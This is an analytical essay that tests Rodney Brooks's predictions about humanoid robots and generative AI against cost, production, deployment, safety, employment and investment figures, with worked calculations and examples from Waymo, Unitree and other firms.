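A minimum force does not imply a minimum cost. Raising that box by a metre takes 98 joules, and at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity costs about 0.0004 cents. Most of the expense is in the machine, whose price depends heavily on how many its maker produces and how. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a car is roughly ten times the size and weight of a humanoid. If humanoids cost as much per kilogram as a $30,000 car, one would sell for $3,000. That is roughly an eighth of the $25,000 or so that the Chinese company Unitree charged on average for a humanoid in 2025, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026), and reaching it would not require a smaller robot. A humanoid has far more precision joints per kilogram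 than a car, so it may never get that cheap, but the argument about electrons is no reason to expect the price to stop falling at a quarter of today's.

Unitree has lowered its prices partly by selling smaller robots, which gives Brooks's argument some support. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* reports that the full-size H1 sold for nearly 600,000 yuan in 2023. The medium-sized G1 now starts at 85,000 yuan, and the cheapest version of the compact R1 at 29,900 yuan, or about $4,500. A buyer who needs a robot to lift what a warehouse worker lifts cannot benefit from the full price drop.

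### Learning curves

People who expect cheap robots often appeal to learning curves, also known as Wright's law. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) gives the standard form:

cost of a unit = starting cost × (total output ÷ total output at the start)^*b*.

Here *b* is negative, and the learning rate, 1 − 2^*b*, is the fraction by which cost falls each time total output doubles. Wright's example was aircraft, which had a learning rate of 20%, so *b* was about −0.32. Solar panels have had about the same rate.

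A learning curve relates cost to the total number of robots ever built, whereas Moore's law and METR's doubling times relate progress to time. Each doubling of that total requires manufacturers to build as many robots as were built before, so cost falls more slowly once the market stops growing quickly. If cost falls 20% per doubling, a fourfold fall takes about 6.2 doublings, which would bring the total to about 74 times its starting level.

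Few humanoids have been made so far. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, give about 2,500 shipped in 2024 and a projection of around 82,000 for 2026. Together these figures make roughly 100,000 by the end of 2026, so 74 times the total would be 7.4 million. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* extends the curve to a billion robots a year. It counts about 16.6 doublings, which at solar's learning rate would cut the cost by 97.5%, or fortyfold, ten times the reduction that Brooks allows.

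It is risky to assume that robots will get cheaper at the rate solar did. According to *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, the learning curve holds only once a technology is commercial, and costs may even rise before then. Denain and Rivière say most humanoid purchases so far are for research or marketing. Some products also get cheaper more slowly than solar. *The International Linear Collider Technical Design Report* (2013) gives an expected cost reduction of 5 to 15% for a proposed particle accelerator's components each time the number produced doubles. For one component, the assumed reduction was 10% for labour and only 5% for materials.

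Counting doublings of whole robots is also misleading, because many of the parts are already in production. A reducer is a set of gears that trades a motor's speed for the turning force a joint needs. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories already make about 3 million precision planetary reducers a year, and that a typical humanoid uses six. If the industry has made 30 million so far, the 44 million more needed for 7.4 million humanoids would be only 1.3 doublings. At a 20% learning rate, reducers would get 25% cheaper, while the learning curve for whole robots implies a 75% drop. The difference matters because actuators (the motors and gears that move the robot) and joints account for over half of the build cost, according to William Blair's *The sub 10 dollar hourly wage*. If those parts stayed at today's price, a robot would still cost more than half as much to build as it does now,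 even if everything else became free.

Reducers may get cheaper for other reasons. They need tolerances of micrometres rather than the nanometres required for chips, and they don't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière note that Chinese suppliers are accepting lower margins and investing aggressively.

They also estimate how quickly output could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, manufacturers could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, or perhaps 5 to 10 million. A total of 7.4 million in the early 2030s is therefore possible, but only if the robots are useful enough to sell.

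### What humanoids have cost so far

Unitree's average humanoid price fell from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*. That is a fall of 72%, or a factor of 3.6. Unitree seems to have achieved nearly all of Brooks's fourfold reduction by the end of the year in which he proposed it.

Unitree's production costs fell much less. Its gross margin on humanoids, the share of the price left after the cost of making them, went from 87.67% to 63.18%. The cost of one robot was therefore

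- in 2023, 593,400 × (1 − 0.8767) ≈ 73,000 yuan
- in 2025, 166,400 × (1 − 0.6318) ≈ 61,000 yuan

which is a fall of only 16%. Nearly all of the price cut came out of Unitree's margin. The company sold just five humanoids in 2023, when buyers had few alternatives, and it later switched to smaller models, so the comparison is rough. But it shows why the much-quoted price fall is poor evidence of learning. By the end of 2025 Unitree had sold 5,632 humanoids, as China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports. From five, that is about ten doublings. The price fell by about 12% per doubling and the cost by less than 2%.

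The company's robot dogs make a better test because it has sold them for longer. Unitree sold 2,403 in 2022 at an average of 38,600 yuan, and another 33,294 over the next three years. By 2025 the average price was 30,300 yuan. Over the same period the company's overall gross margin rose from 44% to 59%. If the margin on the dogs was the same, the cost of making one fell from about 21,500 yuan to 12,300, or roughly 13% per doubling of cumulative sales. The true rate is probably a little higher, since this ignores the dogs sold before 2022.

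Some evidence also suggests faster learning. RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future* cites a Goldman Sachs report that the cost of manufacturing humanoids dropped about 40% in a single year. Denain and Rivière estimate that output has been doubling every six months. Two doublings in that year would imply a learning rate of about 23%.

The learning rate makes an enormous difference to how many robots a fourfold fall would take:

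| Fall in cost per doubling | Doublings needed | Growth in total output | Humanoids built in all, starting from 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as for solar panels | 6.2 | 74 times | 7.4 million |
| 13%, as estimated for robot dogs | 10 | About 1,000 times | 100 million |
| 5%, the slowest accelerator parts | 27 | About 137 million times | 14 trillion |

At 13%, the first fourfold fall is feasible, but a second would bring the total to about 100 billion humanoids, or twelve for every person alive. Brooks's factor of four may then be roughly right as a practical limit, although the cause would be a lack of customers rather than the size of motors. At 20%, a second fourfold fall would take about 550 million humanoids, fewer than the number of cars in the world, and his limit would be too low.

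In March 2026, Robotics & Automation News put humanoid prices at about $16,000 to more than $250,000, with most commercial models between $20,000 and $120,000. Robots from Boston Dynamics, Figure and Apptronik often cost over $150,000. AgiBot, a Chinese rival of Unitree, shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of the year and had revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). If all that revenue came from those robots, the average price was about 200,000 yuan, or $31,000. That is higher than Unitree's average for 2025, so the typical humanoid is not yet very cheap, even though some entry-level models are.

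### The cost of an hour's work

Brooks disputes the forecast that robot labour will cost pennies per hour. In *The disruption of labour by humanoid robots*, RethinkX, a think tank that predicts rapid technological disruption, forecasts that humanoids will enter the market at under $10 an hour and cost under $1 an hour before 2035 and under $0.10 before 2045. RethinkX's *Disruptive economics of humanoid robots* gives a starting range of $2 to $10 an hour, with at least a tenfold improvement every eight years.

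This is a steady exponential over time, which is what Brooks means by exponentialism. If the whole fall from $10 to $0.10 had to come from cheaper hardware, cumulative production would have to double 20.6 times at a 20% learning rate. Starting from about 20,000 humanoids at the end of 2025, manufacturers would have to build about 33 billion. If the starting cost was $2, about 220 million would be enough. Robots that last longer would reduce both numbers.

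The basic sum is

cost per hour = price ÷ hours worked + upkeep, power and supervision per hour.

A $20,000 robot that works for 40,000 hours would cost 50 cents an hour before upkeep, power and supervision. If it lasted only 10,000 hours, it would cost $2 an hour. To reach 40,000 hours, a robot would have to work about 22 hours a day for five years. RethinkX assumes roughly 20,000 hours for first-generation robots. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* calls the battery the main obstacle to long hours, because robots spend too much time idle. Battery packs that workers can swap in minutes, or fast charging during breaks, could reduce that idle time.

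Brooks's conclusion depends on a robot's starting price and working life, but his essay gives neither. A fourfold price cut takes the $20,000 robot to $5,000 and its hardware cost to 12.5 cents an hour, which is close to the pennies he rules out. A $200,000 robot that lasts 20,000 hours starts at $10 an hour, and the same cut lowers that to $2.50.

Supervision matters more than either of them. Suppose one person, paid $25 an hour, looks after ten of the $20,000 robots, and leave out power and upkeep:

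| Assumptions | Cost of an hour's work |
|---|---|
| $20,000 robot, 40,000 hours, ten robots per supervisor | $3.00 |
| Same, but the price falls to $5,000 | $2.63 |
| Same, but the robot lasts 10,000 hours | $4.50 |
| Same, but the robot works at half a person's speed | $6.00 per hour of human work |
| Same, but two robots per supervisor | $13.00 |
| Same, but a hundred robots per supervisor | $0.75 |

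Even if the robots were free, their labour would cost $2.50 an hour in the first case. How many robots one person can look after depends on how often they go wrong. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot making 10,000 movements a day with 99% reliability still makes 100 mistakes. If each mistake takes someone two minutes to fix, at the same wage, that adds $83 a day, or about $4 an hour over a 20-hour day. At 99.9% reliability, mistakes add 42 cents an hour, and at 99.99% they add 4 cents. Labour at pennies per hour would therefore need about 99.99% reliability, the bottom of the range that Brooks says real work requires.

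Electricity is a smaller cost, but a robot that draws 300 watts uses 4.5 cents' worth an hour, nearly half of RethinkX's 10 cents. Brooks's doubt that robots will cost only pennies per hour is therefore more convincing than the argument he gives for it.

Labour at a few dollars an hour would still undercut human wages in rich countries, and is a much easier target. Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026) projects about $2 an hour, including training, for a robot costing $20,000 to $30,000. William Blair assumes the same price range but says only that operating costs could fall below $10 an hour by the early 2030s. The Robot Report describes a leading humanoid that currently costs several hundred thousand dollars and would have to work several shifts a day to pay for itself. A company that already runs several shifts could spend the same money on specialised machinery, which would do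 more work and pay for itself sooner.

### Why a full-size robot is dangerous when it falls

In his September 2025 essay, Brooks also makes a scaling argument about safety. Human legs are springy, and the Achilles tendon stores energy from one step for the next. Today's humanoids have stiff bodies and powerful electric motors. When one starts to lose its balance, the motors put energy into moving its legs quickly, and the legs normally release that energy by pushing against the ground. If the robot falls anyway, its metal legs are already moving fast and can badly injure anyone they hit.

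Brooks argues that a full-size humanoid robot is much less safe to stand next to than a half-size one, so people who have stood next to the smaller kind may underestimate the danger. If every length grows by a factor *s*, mass grows by *s*³, so a robot twice as tall has eight times the mass and, he says, needs eight times the energy to balance. He advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot.

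His formula actually understates the danger. He relies on force = mass × acceleration, which shows that the larger robot needs eight times the force for the same acceleration. But energy is force times distance, and in a robot twice the size the limbs swing twice as far and the body has twice as far to fall. So

energy grows as *s*³ × *s* = *s*⁴,

which is 16 for a robot twice as tall. For one 50% taller, the factor is about 5 instead of his 3.4. A factor of eight would be correct only if the larger robot's limbs moved no faster than the smaller one's.

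Both factors assume that engineers enlarge the same design equally in every direction, which they can avoid. A robot 90 centimetres tall that weighs 20 kilograms, with its centre of mass at half its height, releases about 88 joules when it falls to the ground. A copy with the same proportions at 1.8 metres would weigh 160 kilograms and release about 1,400 joules. If engineers kept the tall robot to 70 kilograms, it would release about 620 joules, or seven times as much as the small one. That is a big improvement, but it still equals the energy of a 10-kilogram box dropped from about 6 metres. Saving weight in the legs is also hard, because a limb's strength depends on its cross-section, which grows only as *s*², so a taller robot needs proportionally thicker legs.

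A reader of the September essay proposed padded carbon-fibre robots that cut power to their motors when they sense a fall. Brooks answered that the limbs are already moving by then, "like an axe falling on you", and that cutting the power does not remove their energy. His objection works against the power cut but not against the padding, which spreads a blow over more time and area.

Another option is to keep people away from the robots. A commenter who appeared to work for Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, pointed out that regulators already accept robots in separate work areas. This solves the immediate safety problem but removes much of the reason for giving a robot a human shape, which is to let it work among people in places built for them. A company that has to fence off an area may as well consider a specialised machine.

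The same commenter said that people were working to extend industrial safety standards to humanoids, and that 24 months was a conservative estimate for a robot that could safely leave its work area in an industrial setting. If the 24 months began at the time of the essay, they end in the second half of 2027. Brooks, who once stood too close to a Digit when it fell, was skeptical of that timeline. He noted that safety approval is hard to get even for wheeled robots, which don't topple over when they lose power. He doesn't expect two-legged robots to be approved for areas shared with people until someone builds a much safer kind of walking robot.

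## Records of how fast both technologies are being put to work

Brooks's doubt about safety approval is part of a wider claim that machines take decades to spread even once they work in a laboratory. In his August 2026 post *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he blames bad forecasts on people confusing four processes that move at very different speeds.

| Process | Brooks's estimate | His examples |
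|---|---|---|
| Turning a research idea into a solid laboratory demonstration | Ten to twenty years, sometimes far longer | Artificial neurons: first model in 1943, success at labelling images in 2012, LLMs a decade later |
| Hype | No figure, but fast | San Francisco buses: no adverts for AI agents in mid-2025, hardly an AI advert about anything else a year later |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Unix and Linux; driverless cars |
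| Reshaping the economy | Over 50 years of large-scale use | Electricity in homes, air travel, shipping containers |

Once a technique works, major improvements arrive every six months or so. Brooks thinks people who watch this rapid progress expect customers to adopt the technology just as quickly.

In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks gives an example from his own research. In 1985 he and two researchers in Toulouse independently invented "loop closing", which helps a robot map a building as it wanders around. The robot's estimate of its position drifts as it moves, but when it recognises a place it has already visited, it can measure the error and correct its estimate of the whole route since then. Others improved the geometry in 1986, and hundreds of people worked on the method over the next twenty years, but it took about thirty years to become practical. Robust.AI's carts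 now depend on it.

At least one of Brooks's own examples counts against him. The first modern container ship sailed in 1956, and by the early 1980s most trading countries had container ports. Containers reshaped trade in roughly half the time he allows.

### Driverless cars from 1987 to 2026

Driverless cars have a longer record than humanoids. Brooks heard Ernst Dickmanns present the motorway drives near Munich in 1987. In 1995 Dickmanns's team sent a Mercedes from Munich to Odense, Denmark, about 1,700 kilometres, and the car did roughly 95% of the driving itself. Brooks thinks most people did not see such cars as practical until 2007, when the US military's research agency held a race for them through mock city streets. Google began its project two years later, and Brooks took his freeway ride, on Highway 101, in 2012.

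Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, 33 years after the talk. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), San Francisco followed in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and limited service began in Austin in 2024. Waymo had about 1,500 cars in those four areas when Brooks published his essay in May 2025.

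Growth since 2024 has been fast but uneven. The figures in the table come from *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* (Oh), *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* (InsideEVs) and *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

| Date | Rides per week | Average doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | |
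| April 2025 | 250,000 | 4.7 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 11 months |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 | No doubling reported in eight months |

In December 2025 Waymo (2025) said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In mid-November 2026 it was still reporting "more than half a million". That round number may be out of date, but Waymo would probably have said so if it were close to a million. Extrapolating from its growth in 2024 would have been the mistake Brooks calls exponentialism.

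The service is also still tiny. In February 2026 Waymo's cars drove about four million miles a week. Over a year, that rate would come to less than 0.01% of the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive. If the mileage doubled every 11 months, it would take nearly ten years to reach 10%.

### The people who help the cars

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks describes three separate groups of people who support driverless taxis. Customer agents take calls from riders. Remote assistants respond to requests from the cars, for instance by instructing one to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers find jobs through an app called Honk and earn around $20 for a small task such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

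Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time, for 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week. The assistants respond to requests for information from the cars but do not steer, and the car can reject their suggestions.

Waymo has not disclosed how often its cars ask. When Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* put the question to seven companies, all of them refused to answer. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that people believe it happens every few miles. Waymo's own figures allow a rough check:

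miles driven per assistant-hour = 4,000,000 ÷ (70 × 168) ≈ 340,

where 168 is the number of hours in a week. If cars asked for help every five miles, each assistant would handle 68 requests an hour, or one every 53 seconds. That is possible if most requests need only a glance and a click. If they took two minutes each, the cars could ask no more than about once every 11 miles. So the figures do not rule out Brooks's estimate, but they do rule out frequent help of the kind that takes several minutes.

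One assistant for every 43 cars is still a large saving over one driver per car, although Waymo also pays people to clean the cars and plug them in. That ratio is much better than the one supervisor for every ten robots in the cost calculations for humanoids. At $25 an hour, a person supervising 43 robots would add 58 cents to the hourly cost of each robot.

This arrangement works poorly when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from staff. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Staff can also give bad advice. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on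 incorrect information from a remote assistant.

### Crashes and the freeway ban

The best independent evidence on safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. Its researchers compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same places between 2021 and 2024:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crashes per mile ÷ human drivers' crashes per mile).

Waymo had 64 crashes serious enough for a person to report to the police in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than the roughly 200 human drivers would have had. Chance alone could easily move that count to anywhere between about 49 and 82, which would put the reduction between 59% and 75%. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the data covered few miles. The researchers also had to judge from written reports which crashes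 a driver would have reported to the police.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two limits. Waymo did not drive on freeways in those years, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Its cars also often travel empty, so fewer people can get hurt. This could partly explain why the figure for injury crashes was 81% lower, but it should matter much less for the 68% figure, which includes crashes that hurt nobody.

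Waymo has since reported 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious ones over 270 million miles to June 2026. The injury figure is close to the institute's and covers more than five times the distance. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software and vehicles keep changing, so older miles may be weak evidence about today's cars.

Waymo has had less success on freeways. It began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025, then paused them everywhere in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, a federal recall report in June described more than a dozen such cases. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July. On 5 November three cars entered a closed stretch of Highway 101, and the next day another tried to pass police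 who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), though Potter counts 15 areas in all. Rides on ordinary streets continue. Waymo's cars now need a person behind the wheel to drive on Highway 101, where Brooks rode in one of their Google predecessors fourteen years earlier.

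### What the cars imply for humanoids

How well this history supports Brooks depends on the date it is measured from. Driverless cars took more than three decades to get from a motorway demonstration to a public service, and construction zones are the sort of rare case that his laws of AI predict will take decades to fix. But once the service worked, rides grew tenfold in under two years. A reader who took the essay's "handful of cities" to mean that driverless cars had stopped spreading would have been badly wrong by 2026. On balance, the case supports Brooks's claim that deployment is slower than promoters expect, but it also shows that a technology he describes as slow can become useful and apparently safer than human drivers.

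It is harder to say whether humanoids will take as long. Dickmanns had to work with 1980s computers, and much of the wait after 1987 was for better chips, sensors and learning methods, all of which humanoid makers have from the start. A robot in a fenced-off area can also drop a box without killing anyone, so it could be useful even if it were much less reliable than a car. But Brooks notes that driving needs only three controls (steering, engine and brakes), while a humanoid has around 80 joints to coordinate. He also thinks Waymo's growth required "Herculean effort", and few humanoid start-ups have a parent company as rich as Google's.

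### Humanoids shipped and humanoids at work

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, more than five times the number of cars in Waymo's fleet in February 2026. But most humanoids so far have gone to research or marketing, while Waymo's cars earn fares.

A reader of Brooks's August post suggested separating three things that suppliers call deployment: a successful demonstration, repeatable operation on the intended task, and a rollout to other sites. Very few humanoids have got past the demonstration stage.

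Agility Robotics has one of the clearest examples of a humanoid robot doing paid work. In 2024 the logistics company GXO began paying to use Agility's robot, Digit, in a warehouse in Georgia, where it carries plastic bins to a conveyor. In November 2025 Agility announced that Digit had moved more than 100,000 bins. Over about 17 months, that averages fewer than 300 per working day, which one person could probably move in a couple of hours.

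Figure reported the same month on a pilot at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly seven months of full-time work for one person. By comparison, one of Brooks's legless Sawyer robots had run for 35,236 hours when a factory in Oregon shut it down in late 2025. This shows that a machine that does not walk can last 35,000 hours, which is near the top of the range in the cost calculations, though one robot is little evidence of the average working life.

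Household use is further behind. The company 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid in October 2025, and planned for remote operators to guide it through chores it had not learned. Customers are therefore partly paying for human labour, which may be cheap if the operator lives in a poorer country but is not automation. Brooks complained in mid-2026 that the homes in humanoid videos are like film sets, with wide, clear walkways and nobody around.

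### The twelve objections

In his January 2026 scorecard, Brooks listed twelve things a person has to accept to believe what many heads of humanoid companies promise. Some are factual claims about the robots, and others are promises he finds absurd. Several of the factual claims were already too strong when he wrote them.

| Brooks's objection | How it holds up |
|---|---|
| 1. No practical work shown | Wrong: Digit and Figure's robots had done some, though it was narrow |
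| 2. Grasping is painfully slow, and usually just a pinch | Mostly right, but speed is improving |
| 3. No human-like use of fingers, or of body and hands together | Partly overtaken within weeks |
| 4. Live demonstrations of handling objects are all teleoperated | Too sweeping: Digit had moved bins by itself at a trade show |
| 5. All plans for homes rely on remote operators | Right about 1X |
| 6. Unsafe to stand near when walking | Holds for full-size robots |
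| 7. Cannot get up after a fall | Wrong |
| 8. Batteries last minutes, not hours | Exaggerated: Unitree lists about two hours for its G1 |
| 9. Cannot recharge themselves | Wrong |
| 10. Cannot physically support elderly people | Holds |
| 11. Promised to do everything within a few years, but do nothing now | Fair about the promises, wrong about "nothing" |
| 12. Promised adoption is orders of magnitude faster than for any earlier technology | The promise is implausible, but the comparison is exaggerated |

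*Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Unitree's G1 was trained to stand up from its back or its front after a fall. In July 2025, the Chinese company UBTech showed its Walker S2 replacing its own battery. Recovering from falls and recharging are fairly ordinary engineering problems, and a critic who lists such problems as lasting obstacles will have to keep removing them as they are solved.

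Brooks's third objection is more important because it concerns dexterity. Later that January, Figure released a video of a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher, closing a drawer with its hip, and taking a single pill out of a box. This answers part of the objection, but companies choose which videos to publish, so outsiders can't tell how often the robot fails. The video also doesn't show a hand finding several things in a bag by feel.

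The objection about elderly people is the strongest of the twelve. Promoters often cite care as a reason for giving robots a human shape, but Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that no robot had reliably demonstrated even one basic care task, such as helping a person out of bed or onto a toilet. Makers are turning to lighter robots because they do less damage when they fall, but a light robot cannot hold up an unsteady adult.

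Brooks's twelfth objection refers to a chief executive who forecast humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030, or about 13 million robots. Even in Denain and Rivière's fastest scenario, world production is still below that number per year at the end of 2030, so Brooks is right to dismiss the forecast. But mobile phones, which went on sale in the United States in 1983, reached about a tenth of the population in eleven years. Reaching a tenth in five years would be roughly twice as fast, not the "many orders of magnitude" he claims.

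### Software that needs no factory

Generative AI is a good test of Brooks's time scales, because a company with enough computers can supply a new user without building or shipping anything. He accepts that copies of software cost nothing to make, but says software still typically takes 20 years or more to scale up, because some businesses wait to see how it works for others and some do not want to change how they work. His example is Unix, which Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Commercial versions were on sale 15 years later, while Windows became the dominant system. Linux, a free version of Unix, appeared in 1991, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Most large computer services and billions of phones now run on Linux.

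Chatbots have spread much faster than Linux did. Google reported more than 650 million monthly users of its Gemini app for the third quarter of 2025. The *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* of Alphabet, Google's owner, reported more than 750 million one quarter later, less than three years after Google opened the chatbot's first version to the public. Alphabet also said it had sold eight million paid seats of the business version within four months of launch. Anyone with a browser could try a chatbot without giving anything up, whereas Linux had to replace systems that already did the same job.

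A monthly user may open the app only once a month, however, and firms have been slower to adopt AI. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI, although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that in the third quarter of 2026, about four years after ChatGPT's release, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day.

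One reader of the August post noted that cars took 50 years to become commonplace, but asked whether such cycles were getting shorter, so that generative AI might need perhaps 10. Brooks replied that the reader was making the mistake of thinking "this time is different". He compared this to believing that one happens to be alive when Jesus returns, and said the comment proved his point about the will to believe.

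His reply explains why someone might want the cycles to be shorter, but not whether they are. The user numbers support the reader's view, since 750 million people in under three years is clearly mass adoption, and it took far less than 20 years. The business figures are closer to what Brooks describes, because a firm that wants to do more with AI than write emails faster has to change who does what and who checks the result. If the share of firms using AI keeps rising at its average pace since ChatGPT appeared, three-quarters will use it by about 2034. That would be faster than Linux but slower than the reader hoped, though adoption seldom rises at a steady pace.

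### Jobs

The promise that investors are paying for is cheap white-collar labour, and wide use does not show that it has arrived. A better sign would be firms employing fewer people in jobs that AI can do. Economists usually look for this by comparing occupations:

effect of AI ≈ change in exposed jobs − change in other jobs.

An exposed job is one whose tasks AI could in principle perform. Suppose, for illustration, that hiring falls by 15% in exposed jobs and by 10% in other jobs. Under this comparison, 5 percentage points of the fall in exposed jobs would be attributed to AI and the other 10 to whatever affected all jobs, such as a weak economy. The method fails if something other than AI hit exposed jobs harder. For example, programmers are among the most exposed workers, and technology firms may have hired fewer of them because they had hired too many people during the pandemic.

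The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported the largest gap, in a paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in the total number of people employed.

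Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Young Canadians were also having trouble getting hired for jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a different cause.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things in different countries. A firm that expects AI to take over some work can stop hiring juniors long before it dismisses anyone, so hiring may fall years before headcount does. Given the Canadian result, a drop in youth hiring after 2022 is not enough to identify AI as the cause. But that result does not rule out a larger effect in American firms, which may have adopted AI sooner.

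The absence of widespread displacement matters more to Brooks's claim about schedules than the exact size of the gap among young workers. As of late 2026, generative AI has not replaced office workers on the scale its promoters describe. But employment data lag behind the models. Managers who cut hiring in early 2026 were reacting to systems from 2025 or earlier, and METR's measurements suggest that models can now complete tasks several times longer than those systems could.

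## Figures on spending, start-up valuations and university research

The first four rows of Brooks's table are nearly the same for generative AI and humanoid robots. But generative AI involves so much more money that his prediction of regret is mostly about generative AI.

### Spending on each technology

In May 2025, "tens of billions" roughly described what each of the largest technology companies was spending on generative AI, but by late 2026 it was far too low. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on buildings, chips and other long-lived equipment in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84% more than a year earlier, which implies about $114 billion in the same quarter of 2025. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, puts their 2026 spending at nearly three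 times the 2024 level.

Not all of this spending is for generative AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion of the quarter's total, including $51.1 billion on its cloud business, which also runs ordinary websites and databases. Even if only half of the four companies' spending this year is for generative AI, that half comes to about $360 billion.

The best figures for humanoids cover venture investment. F-Prime's *State of Robotics* (2026) reports $6.1 billion in 2025 for humanoids and AI models meant to control many kinds of robot, excluding Asia. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* gives about $3 billion for humanoids alone. *Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (Faisal, 2026) reports F-Prime's newer totals for all robotics, including driverless cars and weapons.

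| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the four companies | About $250 billion | About $114 billion in the third quarter alone | $720–740 billion expected |
| Venture money for humanoids and robot models | $2.0 billion | $6.1 billion | No separate figure |
| Venture money for all robotics | $19.9 billion | $22.1 billion | $60.7 billion projected |

Prosus Ventures (2026), which counts more broadly, expects $89 billion for robotics this year. If humanoids and robot models received a quarter of F-Prime's lower total, that would be about $15 billion, or 2% of what the four companies are spending on equipment.

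Venture totals omit what companies spend on their own robots, and few companies publish that figure. But Tesla, which has one of the largest humanoid programmes, had capital spending of only about $8.5 billion in 2025 for everything it makes. Four months after the essay, Brooks himself gave a lower range for the money going into training humanoids, "hundreds of millions, or perhaps many billions of dollars" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*). The essay's figure of tens of billions for humanoids was almost certainly too high when he wrote it.

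Money raised from investors is a fairer comparison than equipment budgets, and the gap is similar. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. The largest rounds Faisal lists this year for companies making humanoids or robot models were $1.4 billion each, raised by NEURA Robotics and Skild AI. Most of the money people could regret is therefore in generative AI, where Brooks's technical case is weaker.

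### Valuations before products

Brooks is right that investors in both fields have valued start-ups in the billions before the companies had anything to sell. Clear examples date from both before and after the essay.

| Start-up | Early valuation | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (AI models) | $5 billion in September 2024, under three months after its launch | $32 billion by April 2025, still with no product; its chief executive left for Meta that summer |
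| Thinking Machines Lab (AI models) | $12 billion in July 2025, on a $2 billion seed round | First product, a service for fine-tuning models, in October 2025 |
| Figure (humanoids) | $2.6 billion in February 2024 | $39 billion in September 2025 |
| Humanoid (humanoids) | $1.35 billion in July 2026 | First trial deployments planned for late 2026 |

SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026) reports the last of these rounds. The British company was about two years old. Harper's *Humanoid Robot Funding Is Accelerating* notes that its robot rolls on wheels.

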